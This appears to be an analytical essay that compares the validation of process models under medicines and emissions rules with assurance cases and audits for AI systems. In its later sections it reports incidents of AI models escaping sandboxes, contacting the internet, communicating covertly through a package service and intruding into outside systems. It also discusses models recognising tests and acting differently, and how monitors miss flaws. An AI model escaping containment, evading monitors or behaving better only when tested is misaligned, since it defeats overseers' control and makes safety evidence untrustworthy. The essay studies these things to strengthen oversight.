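T² is good at finding unusual combinations of inputs. Suppose a gas turbine's fuel flow and exhaust temperature normally rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. If fuel flow is 1.5 standard deviations above its average and exhaust temperature is 1.5 below, neither value is unusual by itself, but T² is 45. If both were 1.5 above average, T² would be only 2.4. EPA made the software at Cambridge reject combinations like the first.

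T-squared can't detect a process change that doesn't affect the model's inputs, so it would stay low for both the clogged blender and the worn burner. It can also miss a contaminant that alters the spectrum in a way the scores don't capture, so modellers often add a second statistic to measure what the scores leave out. T-squared may also flag a harmless difference, such as a new supplier's slightly coarser powder.

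In a hybrid, what an alarm can detect depends on where the company puts it. In the wood-compound model, an alarm on the starting settings would miss a run that later drifts into an unfamiliar mixture, but an alarm on the network's own inputs could catch it.

The company has to compare predictions with measurements to detect a change in the process. EMA suggests plotting the differences, called residuals, on control charts over time. These charts can be slow to reveal a bias. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 2%, and a process change makes its predictions 2% too low on average. If the alarm is triggered only when a single difference exceeds 6%, each test has about a 2.3% chance of triggering it, so detection takes 44 tests on average. At one laboratory test a day, that is about six weeks. If the company instead averages the tests in groups of nine, with an equally strict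 limit, detection takes about 18 tests on average. O'Connor and colleagues suggest separate criteria for a model's typical error and its bias, and this example shows why a limit on bias is useful.

### Minor, moderate and major changes

FDA's draft gives two tests for how a company should report a change: how much it affects the model's performance, and how much it affects the quality of the product. O'Connor and colleagues apply the same two tests to hypothetical cases. (A dash means that they don't give a separate rating.)

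| Model | Change | Effect on performance | Effect on quality | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residence time model that diverts bad tablets | Refit a constant because a new supplier's powder flows differently | Low | Low | Minor |
| Residence time model that diverts bad tablets | New model structure after a change of equipment | High | Low | Moderate |
| Infrared model used to release tablets | Update with different acceptance criteria | High | High | Major |
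| Learned models that predict protein concentration | Retrain on more production runs | – | – | Minor |
| Learned models that predict protein concentration | Accept larger errors, or add inputs | – | – | Moderate |

The classes resemble those in FDA's regulations, under which a company needs approval before a major change, notifies the agency of a moderate one, and lists a minor one in its annual report. But O'Connor and colleagues say the classes don't cover when a company must notify a regulator, so the table can't be used to decide that.

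The infrared and protein examples both involve acceptance criteria, but only the infrared change counts as major. That makes sense because the infrared model helps to release tablets, while laboratory tests confirm the protein predictions. O'Connor and colleagues don't say whether the infrared criteria become looser or stricter, though looser criteria are the obvious danger to patients.

Treating a looser acceptance criterion as a major change is right for a high-risk model, even though it doesn't alter the model's predictions. Acceptance criteria determine which models the company may keep using, and its freedom to refit and retrain in the factory depends on those criteria staying as the regulator agreed them.

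The supplier example is harder to accept as a general rule. In the tank example, the mean residence time was 60 seconds and the predicted dip was 7.9%. If a new powder shortens the time to 57 seconds, the dip becomes 8.2%, a change hardly worth reporting to the regulator. If it shortens the time to 30 seconds, the dip becomes 12.6% and the line would have to reject tablets that it used to keep. Both cases involve refitting one constant after a change of supplier. A protocol could separate them by calling a refit minor only if the constant changes by less than, say, 10%.

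That 10% should be measured from the value the regulator approved, not from the latest one. Otherwise, ten refits that each cut the residence time by 7% would more than halve it, and each would count as minor.

A gap also appears when the powder changes and nobody refits the model, because the model is then wrong even though the company has made no change to it that anyone could classify. PIC/S covers this case in draft Annex 22, the proposed European text on AI in medicine factories. A company would have to put the model, the computer system and the whole process under change control, including any physical objects the model uses as input. It would have to record every change, decide whether the model needs retesting, and fully justify any decision not to retest.

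Changing where a model is used can do as much damage as changing the powder. The AI tool trained on reports from a sterile site hadn't changed when it underrated problems at a packaging site. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on. An alarm on the inputs might also have helped.

### Agreeing on a change in advance

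A company that has to wait for approval may put off improving its model. ICH Q12, a guideline on managing medicines after approval that FDA issued in 2021, offers two ways to agree in advance on how changes will be handled. Under FDA's draft, companies may use both for AI models.

One option is to agree on the "established conditions", the parts of the dossier that a company can't change without telling the regulator. A company could propose its model's maximum prediction error as an established condition and leave out the fitted constants. It could then refit the constants as long as the error stayed below the maximum. This works for a model whose important outputs are all easy to measure. It would work poorly for the glucose model if the maximum applied only to biomass.

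The other is a change plan, which FDA calls a comparability protocol and ICH calls a post-approval change management protocol. Suppose a company expects to install a larger blender in two years. It submits a plan that describes the new blender, the tests it will run on the updated model, and the results that would count as a pass. The regulator reviews the plan and agrees to a quicker route for reporting the change. When the blender arrives, the company runs the tests, and it can use that route only if the model passes. That route may let the company use the model before the regulator has looked at the results.

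The main advantage, apart from speed, is that the company and the regulator agree on the evidence before anyone knows the results. A company that has already bought the blender and stopped the line has an incentive to argue that a borderline result is good enough. But a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and its tests may be wrong for a blender that mixes in an unexpected way.

The European Union has similar tools. O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, interviewed Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's working group of manufacturing inspectors. Cuddy said that a new article in the EU's rules on changes to medicines gives these tools a legal basis. He added that they usually depend on a company understanding its product and process unusually well. The rules also now allow for ICH's product lifecycle management document. Cuddy doesn't think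 the EU needs it, because the EU's own system is already detailed, but EMA will accept it from companies that want a single global dossier.

All these arrangements depend on the factory's quality system working properly, because the regulator no longer sees many of the changes and a good protocol achieves little if the factory doesn't follow it. EMA's inspectors are sensibly running a pilot on how an inspection can show that a company manages changes well, and whether the company's manufacturing certificate can serve as the main evidence of that.

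FDA has a similar scheme for medical devices that contain AI, under a 2022 law. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of software that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it misses no more fractures than the old one. The plan couldn't cover using the software to look for tumours, because that would be a new purpose.

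FDA's guidance on these plans, finalised in December 2024, allows for both automatic and manual changes. In its draft for medicine factories, FDA also expects some AI models to adapt without human intervention, and it tells companies to anticipate and evaluate such changes. European regulators have proposed a much stricter rule.

### Why draft Annex 22 requires frozen models

Under the PIC/S draft, a company could use an AI model in a critical application only if the model were frozen, so that it doesn't learn from new data while in use, and deterministic, so that identical inputs always give identical outputs. An application is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. PIC/S explicitly rules out generative AI and large language models for such applications. Companies could use them for less critical work if qualified staff made sure the outputs were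 suitable.

There is a strong case for freezing. The draft calls for independent test data, separate subgroups and criteria fixed in advance, which all provide evidence about the version the company tested. If the model keeps learning, that version no longer exists. The company can still update a frozen model by retraining it, testing it again and releasing a new version. But a frozen model can't adapt to a process that drifts, so PIC/S also asks companies to monitor the model's performance and any drift in its inputs. The draft gives changed lighting as an example of what could affect a model's results.

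The case for requiring identical outputs is weaker. Identical outputs help an investigator reproduce a bad decision, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A developer can make a language model much more repeatable by having it always choose the most likely next word, but this does not make its answers more accurate. Laboratory assays give slightly different results when repeated, and regulators ask how large the differences are. A company could measure the variation in a model's outputs in the same way.

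The line between a frozen model and an adaptive one is also unclear. EMA's 2024 text mentions updating a model every ten operating hours. Fully testing each update on new, independent data would be too slow for any factory, but without that testing the model would effectively be adaptive.

The line is harder to draw for hybrids. In the powder dryer that Hovione presented to EMA, the near-infrared part can stay frozen while the software keeps adjusting the mechanistic part to agree with it. The draft covers models that get their abilities from training rather than explicit programming. A modeller could argue that the equations fall outside that definition, so the adjustments don't matter. An inspector could reply that the whole system changes its predictions in response to new data. Engineers have adjusted equations to live measurements for decades, and it would be odd if adding a frozen learned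 part made that unacceptable. The final text should specify which reading applies.

### The objections and the 2026 workshop

Drug companies mostly objected to judging models by their technology. At a meeting in February, industry associations asked for more flexibility, including the possible use of generative AI in critical applications within a robust, risk-based framework (EMA, 2026). The regulators replied that they had no position yet and would pass the request to the people revising the draft.

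Cuddy told O'Connell that the drafting group would consider judging a model by how it affects patients and product quality, and by how well a company can reduce the risks, rather than by whether it is deterministic. This would bring the annex closer to EMA's approach to process models, where a model's grade depends mainly on its use. Commenters also wanted a section on training data and bias, which the draft doesn't have.

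EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to the event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency wanted to know whether guardrails, which are checks that block or flag a model's bad outputs, can make generative AI safe enough. It asked experts how reliably guardrails catch invented data, what evidence would prove it, whether guardrails keep working after a model update, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of guardrails and human oversight.

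Collecting enough evidence that a guardrail works can be difficult. If a language model makes a serious error in one of every 100 batch records and a guardrail catches 95% of those errors, only one record in 2,000 will contain an uncaught error. But to show with 95% confidence that the guardrail misses fewer than 5% of errors, the company would have to test it on 59 errors and find that it caught them all. At one error per 100 records, that would take about 5,900 records. Planting errors would be much quicker, but planted errors may be easier to catch than the model's own.

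EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists industry representatives as the leaders of all six topics. EFPIA led three, the Parenteral Drug Association two and ISPE one. These groups know how factories work, so they were a good choice for the sessions on validation and incidents. But EFPIA also led the session on the limits of risk-based controls, and companies that want to use the technology aren't the most likely to name decisions it should never make. EMA also invited academics and other regulators. It expected the workshop to produce a report, but none seems to have appeared.

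In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) predicts that the ban may not survive but argues that its removal won't matter, because language models conflict with the draft's other requirements. A company can't prove that its test data were absent from a training set it has never seen. A model's explanation of its answer may have been constructed afterwards, and the probabilities it assigns to words don't show how likely a statement is to be true.

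The last two objections are serious. The problem with test data is easier to solve, because PIC/S allows companies to collect test data after training. A deviation report written in December can't have been in the training data of a model frozen in June.

That solution works only as long as the model stays the same. Many companies would use a language model that runs on a supplier's computers, and the supplier might update it without the factory noticing. The draft requires companies to detect unauthorised changes, which is difficult if they can't inspect the model. Rerunning a fixed set of questions every day, much as the Cambridge power plant does with old inputs to its emissions model, would reveal some updates, but the comparison would be less clear if the model's answers vary anyway. EMA asked the workshop's experts how companies can track changes and still be able to audit the model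 when a cloud supplier controls it. A contract that requires notice of every update and keeps the old version available during retesting would help a lot.

The annex is not final, so EMA may still soften its proposed restriction to frozen, deterministic models. In February, EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but the June minutes of its data and AI group give early 2027 instead. Pharmaceutical Online still described the text as a consultation draft in November.

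## Which practices carry over to assurance cases for AI?

Draft Annex 22 would keep language models out of critical decisions in medicine factories, but the same kind of model already writes a lot of the world's software. AI developers have begun to write assurance cases, which are their counterpart to the regulatory dossier. Several practices from medicines and emissions rules would make these cases more convincing, but all would need some adjustment. The equations are the hardest part to replace, because there are no accepted equations for a general-purpose model.

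### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose a company that runs a web shop uses a coding agent, a program built on a language model. The agent reads a task, edits the shop's code and submits the change. A programmer reviews every change before it goes live. The company wants to show that the agent rarely introduces serious security flaws, meaning ones that would let an outsider read or alter customers' data.

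An assurance case for the agent starts with the claim that fewer than one in 1,000 of its changes to the shop contains a serious flaw. The evidence might be the results of test tasks. The argument that those results support the claim has to establish that the test tasks resemble the shop's real ones, that the people checking the results would have noticed a flaw, and that the agent works as carefully on real tasks as on tests. Each of these smaller claims needs its own evidence.

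*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case holds. Reviewers look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording how serious each defeater is and, if someone dismisses it, why. A typical defeater is a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the scope of the claim. The glucose model had this problem because its biomass data couldn't support a claim about glucose.

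Safety cases are much older than modern AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the UK nuclear industry. Engineers now use them for aircraft, cars and healthcare. In those industries, engineers start a case during design and keep using it until the system is retired.

### How AI developers use them now

In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic and helped write an early template, *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It covers an "inability" argument, which holds that a system is safe because it can't do something dangerous, in this case carry out cyberattacks. The writer identifies ways the system could cause harm, chooses test tasks to represent each one, sets the test conditions and connects the results to the claim. The institute's summary, *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*,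 recommends this approach for some systems of that time.

Inability arguments stop working once a model does well on the tests. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported significant improvement by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on multi-step simulated attacks. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards will hold, which is harder because the developer must think of every important route to harm.

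OpenAI has moved towards writing such arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including sandboxes that limit what a model can reach and monitoring of what it does. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the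 model.

Existing safety cases do not yet prove that an AI system is safe. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write for the AI Security Institute that full and correct safety cases aren't yet possible. They don't know how to word the top claim, how to quantify confidence, or how far test results generalise.

Feakins and colleagues are harsher. They object that one of the template's claims, that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. They also object that most AI cases begin when the model is finished, whereas an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because it passed a test. OpenAI's plan to document training partly answers this second objection. Greenblatt thinks that writing a case distorts the writer's judgement and that developers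 should concentrate on gathering evidence. Such distortion is a real danger for anyone who has to defend a conclusion they have already reached, and it is one reason to borrow from regulators who make companies commit to a test beforehand.

AI assurance has already borrowed some of these practices. A UK government paper on AI safety processes proposed that companies specify risk thresholds in advance, along with the safeguards each would trigger. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists types of claim, including claims that a system is safe only under certain constraints. The entries in the last column of this table go beyond these papers and are inferred from the rules for medicines and emissions.

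| Practice | Part of the case it strengthens | Already proposed for AI | Inferred from medicines and emissions rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow context of use | Scope | A stated scope (*Safety cases for frontier AI*) | List the other evidence behind each decision |
| Risk graded by influence and consequence | Objectives | Risk as probability and severity (Feakins and colleagues) | Rate influence separately and count each safeguard once |
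| Criteria fixed before testing | Link from evidence to claim | Thresholds set in advance (UK government) | Derive the pass mark from tolerable harm, and treat relaxing it as a major change |
| Stated validity domain | Scope and evidence | Claims limited by constraints (*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*) | Give tasks outside the tested range extra checks |
| Tests of the parts and the whole | Argument | Analysis of components and system (Feakins and colleagues) | Compare the measured result with what the parts predict |

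### A narrow use, graded by its possible harm

A good context of use for the shop would be "The agent edits the shop's existing code, has no access to passwords or live servers, and submits each change to a programmer who can reject it." The agent would need a new assurance case before it could manage the servers, even if it used the same model.

A drug company builds a model for one job, but an AI developer may sell the same model for thousands of uses, so writing every assurance case from scratch would be impractical. The developer could instead supply shared evidence about the model, and each customer with a high-stakes use could add evidence about its own tasks and safeguards. EMA's qualification of Simcyp works roughly this way.

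A model can cause harm before it has any customers. 日本時事新聞 reports that in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A case about the coding agent's work on the shop would not have helped. But training and testing are also contexts of use, so a developer can write a case for "this training run, in this sandbox, with no internet access". OpenAI now wants something close to this before a run continues.

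Risk grading would need a bigger change, because AI developers mostly grade models by what they can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Astra would therefore be Critical for cybersecurity whether it was correcting spelling or rewriting a login page, although a medicines regulator would grade those two uses very differently.

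For the shop, the question of interest is whether a change is safe to publish. A wrong answer could expose every customer's data, so the consequence is high. The programmers review each change, which suggests that the agent's influence is only medium, but that depends on how carefully they read. If the agent makes a million changes a year and each review takes 20 minutes, the company needs about 185 full-time reviewers. With 50, it can spend about five minutes on each change, which is long enough to see that a page is broken but probably too short to notice a missing permission check deep in the code.

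The sensible grade is therefore high until the company has measured what share of flaws its reviewers catch. If they found nine out of ten in a fair test, medium would be reasonable. The company couldn't then use the same reviewers to lower the consequence rating.

This scheme is hard to apply to general-purpose models because their developers often don't know what decisions customers will base on them. Feakins and colleagues also note that if a deployment has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity looks infinite. Every such use would then get the top grade, so the grid couldn't distinguish between them.

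The two kinds of grading can work together. A capability rating can set the minimum safeguards for the model wherever it runs, and influence and consequence can determine how much more evidence a particular use needs. Capability also affects consequence, because an agent built on a model like Astra might be able to attack the shop's systems from inside, which is much worse than writing a careless line of code.

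For catastrophic risks, Feakins and colleagues suggest the UK principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner of a risk keeps reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Developers can follow this principle even when they can't calculate a risk, though people will disagree about what cost is disproportionate to a small chance of disaster.

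### Where the pass mark comes from

An AI safety case often puts a number in its top claim without justifying it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked case with a target of 1 in 10,000. Its table of defeaters records that the target has no derivation or confidence assessment, and lists the problem as open.

The shop could derive its target flaw rate from the harm it is prepared to accept. Suppose the agent makes a million changes a year, the shop can tolerate ten serious flaws reaching customers in that time, and reviewers catch nine flaws in ten. The agent may then introduce 100 serious flaws a year, which is 0.01% of its changes. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 clean tests. If the shop can run only 3,000, it should say so in the assurance case and either improve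 its reviews or use the agent less, rather than quietly loosen the target to 0.1%.

Fixing the test conditions in advance is especially important when testing AI for dangerous capabilities, because careless testing usually makes the model look safer. In a cyberattack test, for example, the model will fail at things it could have done with better tools or more attempts. Careless testing of a drug company's factory model, by contrast, usually makes that model look less accurate. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, finds that developers' policies share an intention not to underestimate capabilities. An assurance case should turn that intention into a minimum effort by specifying the tools, the number of attempts and the hours that skilled people will spend trying to make the model succeed.

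AI changes so quickly that a criterion may be out of date within months, and OpenAI expects its own guidelines to keep evolving. This is a good reason to let developers add tests or tighten criteria at any time, but not to let them relax a criterion after seeing the results. EMA already makes this distinction in its maintenance protocols.

### A validity domain made of text

A dryer model has a few inputs, and engineers can state the tested range for each. A coding agent's input is a task description and perhaps thousands of files, so almost every real task differs from the tests in some way. A strict reader could conclude that the agent is almost always outside its validity domain.

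The shop can still limit many things it controls. For example, it could let the agent edit only certain folders, in two programming languages, with changes of at most 300 lines, and test the agent across that range. Software can enforce those limits without understanding the task. A task outside the limits would go to a programmer, or the agent would do it and two people would review the work. EPA's emissions rules suggest the second option, since they require a plant to report its maximum possible emissions when its model can't give a valid answer.

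Enforced limits don't distinguish tasks by what they do. One 50-line task might change a button, while another in the same folder changes who may see an invoice. An alarm such as T-squared, applied to the model's numerical representation of each task, might flag some unfamiliar tasks, but it could miss one whose description differs from a familiar one by a single crucial word. The company therefore also needs to divide real tasks into types, find out how common each type is and test each one.

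### Why each safeguard also needs testing in combination

The coding agent is one part of a system that also includes a sandbox, the programmers and perhaps a software monitor that looks for suspicious actions. Testing each part separately shows where a failure comes from. The shop could give reviewers changes with planted flaws and count how many they find, then do the same with the monitor.

If the monitor and the reviewers each miss 10% of flaws, and they miss them independently, 1% of flaws will get past both. If they miss the same subtle flaws, up to 10% could get through. A company can test for this by running both on the same planted flaws and measuring how many get past both. A rate well above 1% would reveal a shared weakness.

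OpenAI's incidents show why validating each part separately isn't enough. In the July break-in, the models wrote files to a service that staff used to install software packages. Agents that were supposed to be separate exchanged messages through it, and the models also used it to reach the internet. The service was working normally. Testing each agent's sandbox without the service would have missed both problems.

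A second incident began on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a fault in the internet address lookup system and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for roughly another two and a half hours. A test of the detector alone would have given an excellent result and missed the delay in stopping the job. OpenAI's monitors now stop such a job automatically, and its strongest models work in teams to look for ways to escape containment.

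The number of combinations grows quickly, so no developer can test them all, but a developer can start with the ones its argument relies on. If a case relies on reviewers to catch the agent's mistakes, the developer should test the agent and the reviewers together.

### What 3,000 clean tests support

Suppose the agent completes 3,000 independent test tasks and the checkers find no serious flaw. We can then be 95% confident that its rate of serious flaws is below 0.1%. Over a million real tasks, it could still produce up to about 1,000 serious flaws before review. If reviewers miss three in ten, about 300 could reach customers.

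Even that claim assumes that everything about the tests is right. The table shows how it weakens under some invented but plausible faults.

| What is wrong with the tests | Limit on the failure rate | Flaws allowed in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| The checkers find only 80% of flaws | 0.125% | 1,250 |
| A tenth of real tasks are of an untested type, with a failure rate of 2% | 0.29% | 2,900 |
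| The agent recognises 80% of the tests and takes more care in them | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| All three faults | 0.76% | 7,600 |

The checkers are the reference method here. If they would notice only 80% of flaws, finding none limits the rate of flaws they would notice, not the rate of all flaws. If the first limit is 0.1%, the second is 0.1% / 0.8, or 0.125%.

The effect of an untested type of task follows from a weighted average:

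p = (1 − w) · a + w · b

Here w is the share of real tasks that the tests left out, a is the failure rate on the tested types, and b is the failure rate on the untested types. With w = 0.1, a = 0.1% and b = 2%, the overall failure rate is 0.29%. The 2% is a guess, and the tests can't correct it because they contain no tasks of those types. If the company knows nothing about b, it can only guarantee that the overall rate is no higher than about 10%, since the agent might fail every untested task. Keeping the agent away from those tasks would restore the original claim.

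The 3,000 tasks also need to be independent. If the company generated them from ten templates, the agent may have passed the same few tests hundreds of times.

### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a freeze-drying model used to make vaccines, a language model can often tell whether it is being tested or put to real use. If an agent recognises a test and takes more care, its clean result is evidence only about how it behaves in tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests in the table, the remaining 600 informative results support only the claim that its failure rate in real use is below 0.5%. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no limit on that rate.

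The evidence that models can recognise tests is strong. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked nine frontier models to classify records as tests or real use. The score was the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for sessions where a model worked as an agent. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and newer tests, and got scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

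In their coding results, GPT-5.4 classed almost none of the sessions from one set of tasks as tests when asked about the motive behind the session, but at least 89% of the same sessions when asked where the session came from. Whether a model recognizes a realistic task as a test can apparently depend on which question it is asked.

These studies asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the matter while it is working. Nor does recognising a test mean acting differently. Here the evidence is mixed:

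- *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. In a 2025 experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a study by Knecht and colleagues, also from 2026, which found that a reasoning model's statements about being tested had little effect on its behaviour.
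- In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the interaction as a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. Yet Anthropic saw such statements rise from 20% to 80% while it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Li and colleagues note. The rate evidently depends a great deal on the model and the test.

The Abdelnabi and Salem experiment is the most informative of these because it changed the representation and observed the effect. Without such a change, a model might mention a test and refuse a request only because the request was strange. But the experiment concerned harmful requests, so it doesn't show that a coding agent writes safer code when it recognises a test. The agent could even be more careless if it treats the task as an exercise without consequences. An assessor shouldn't assume that the effect is large or that it is zero.

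*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Making the tests more realistic is better than discarding those in which the agent mentions a test, which would be easy but would miss the tests that the agent recognises without saying so. Realistic tests are difficult to build, though. When the AI Security Institute put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was, the agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the operators was.

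OpenAI tests how a new model behaves by replaying records of its staff's work with its coding assistant, so the tasks are real but the session is simulated. A replay still carries traces of the original session. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of old conversations, the scores still depended on which family of models had taken part in the original.

The shop has a better option, because every change already gets a review. It could run a pilot on real tasks, choose 3,000 changes at random after the agent has finished them, and have security experts examine each one for several hours. The agent couldn't tell which changes would be chosen, and random selection would make the tasks typical of the pilot. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, about three of those changes would contain a serious flaw, so the experts should finish before the changes go live. This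 proposal resembles EPA's tests at a working smokestack and is an inference from them. It would be reckless where a single failure could be catastrophic.

### What could replace the equations?

A mass balance in a hybrid model still holds under untested conditions, and engineers can use it to decide what to measure when looking for a hidden error. There are no accepted equations for predicting what a general-purpose language model will do with a new task. Two kinds of work could partly make up for this.

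Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. Their work might give assessors something like the glucose reading, a measurement from inside the system that doesn't depend on the final output. Feakins and colleagues mention a proposal to use a qualitative understanding of a model's internals in safety cases.

Heidari and colleagues tried to measure test recognition this way in six open models. They compared each model's internal activity after prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an evaluator, and used the difference as a probe. At each model's best layer, the probe separated tests from real conversations with a score above 0.7. That is clearly better than guessing, but a probe scoring exactly 0.7 would put three in ten random pairs of a test and a real conversation in the wrong order.

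The correlation between the probe's readings and what the models wrote also never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. Yet when the researchers pushed a model's activity towards the "test" side, the model usually wrote more about being tested. The probe had evidently detected something that influences the output, but its readings couldn't show which answers were influenced.

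A tablet company would settle such a disagreement with a laboratory assay, but no equivalent assay exists for whether a model has recognised a test. Researchers can partly get around this by building a model for which they already know the answer. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. The result is good, and the method is like checking an instrument against a reference sample. It remains unclear whether the adjustment works on a model that learned to behave differently during tests through ordinary training, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

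For now, a worrying reading from an interpretability probe can justify more testing, but a reassuring one shouldn't reduce the number of tests, because the developer has no measurement of how often the probe misses problems.

Formal verification gives much stronger guarantees about much narrower matters. Engineers specify a property and construct a computer-checked proof that a program always has it. Feakins and colleagues expect these methods to struggle with large general-purpose neural networks, but the shop doesn't have to prove anything about the network. It could install a check that rejects any code change without a proof that text typed by a customer can never run as a database command. This would prevent one common type of attack through that code, whatever the agent wrote and whether or not it recognised a test.

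Such a gate is the closest thing to a mass balance in this system, though this comparison is an inference that Feakins and colleagues don't make. The gate still applies outside the test data and doesn't rely on the agent behaving well. If it removed the types of flaw that make up 60% of the total, the limit of 1,000 flaws in a million tasks would fall to 400, provided that real tasks produce the mix of flaws the company assumed.

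The guarantee covers only the properties someone wrote into the specification. A proof that each of OpenAI's agents had its own sealed sandbox might have been valid in July and still have left out the package service through which they communicated. The wrong yield in the glucose model was the same sort of mistake. For the shop, the hardest property to specify is who may see what. A programmer who forgets that former employees must lose access will also leave that rule out of the specification, and the gate will accept code that lets them in.

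## Which practices carry over to AI audits and model updates?

An assurance case has the same weakness as a dossier, because the company seeking permission writes it. Medicines regulators deal with this by sending inspectors, who may enter a factory without the company's consent. Outside evaluators of AI systems still mostly need the developer's permission for access, though European and American law has begun to change that.

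### What gives an outside examiner access

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, will have to pass a conformity assessment before anyone sells it. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most uses, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) does this assessment itself. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems, and for products such as medical devices that already needed one.

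These rules don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that this law has been in force since 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay was partly due to a lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without the other standards assessors have no agreed way to decide what that means.

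The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Access can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex governs how the Commission picks independent experts to help. Developers must also tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models.

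The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice. Signatories should have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they looked for an evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it means the code can't guarantee an outside evaluation. Following the code also doesn't create a presumption of compliance, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

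Illinois passed the first US state law that requires audits of AI developers. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no such requirement (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

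Everything else depends on developers' consent. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in July 2026 the White House was close to finishing a framework for reviewing models before release. That framework was also voluntary, at least formally.

### Inspectors and auditors

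US law lets FDA inspectors enter a medicine factory at any reasonable time. If the owner refuses, the drugs made there legally count as adulterated and nobody may sell them. European inspectors can arrive unannounced. Regulators can also withhold approval, which is the bigger threat because a new drug earns nothing until the agency approves it.

| | FDA inspector | EU AI Office | Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Evaluator working by agreement |
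|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the examiner? | The agency | The Commission | The developer | The developer and the evaluator |
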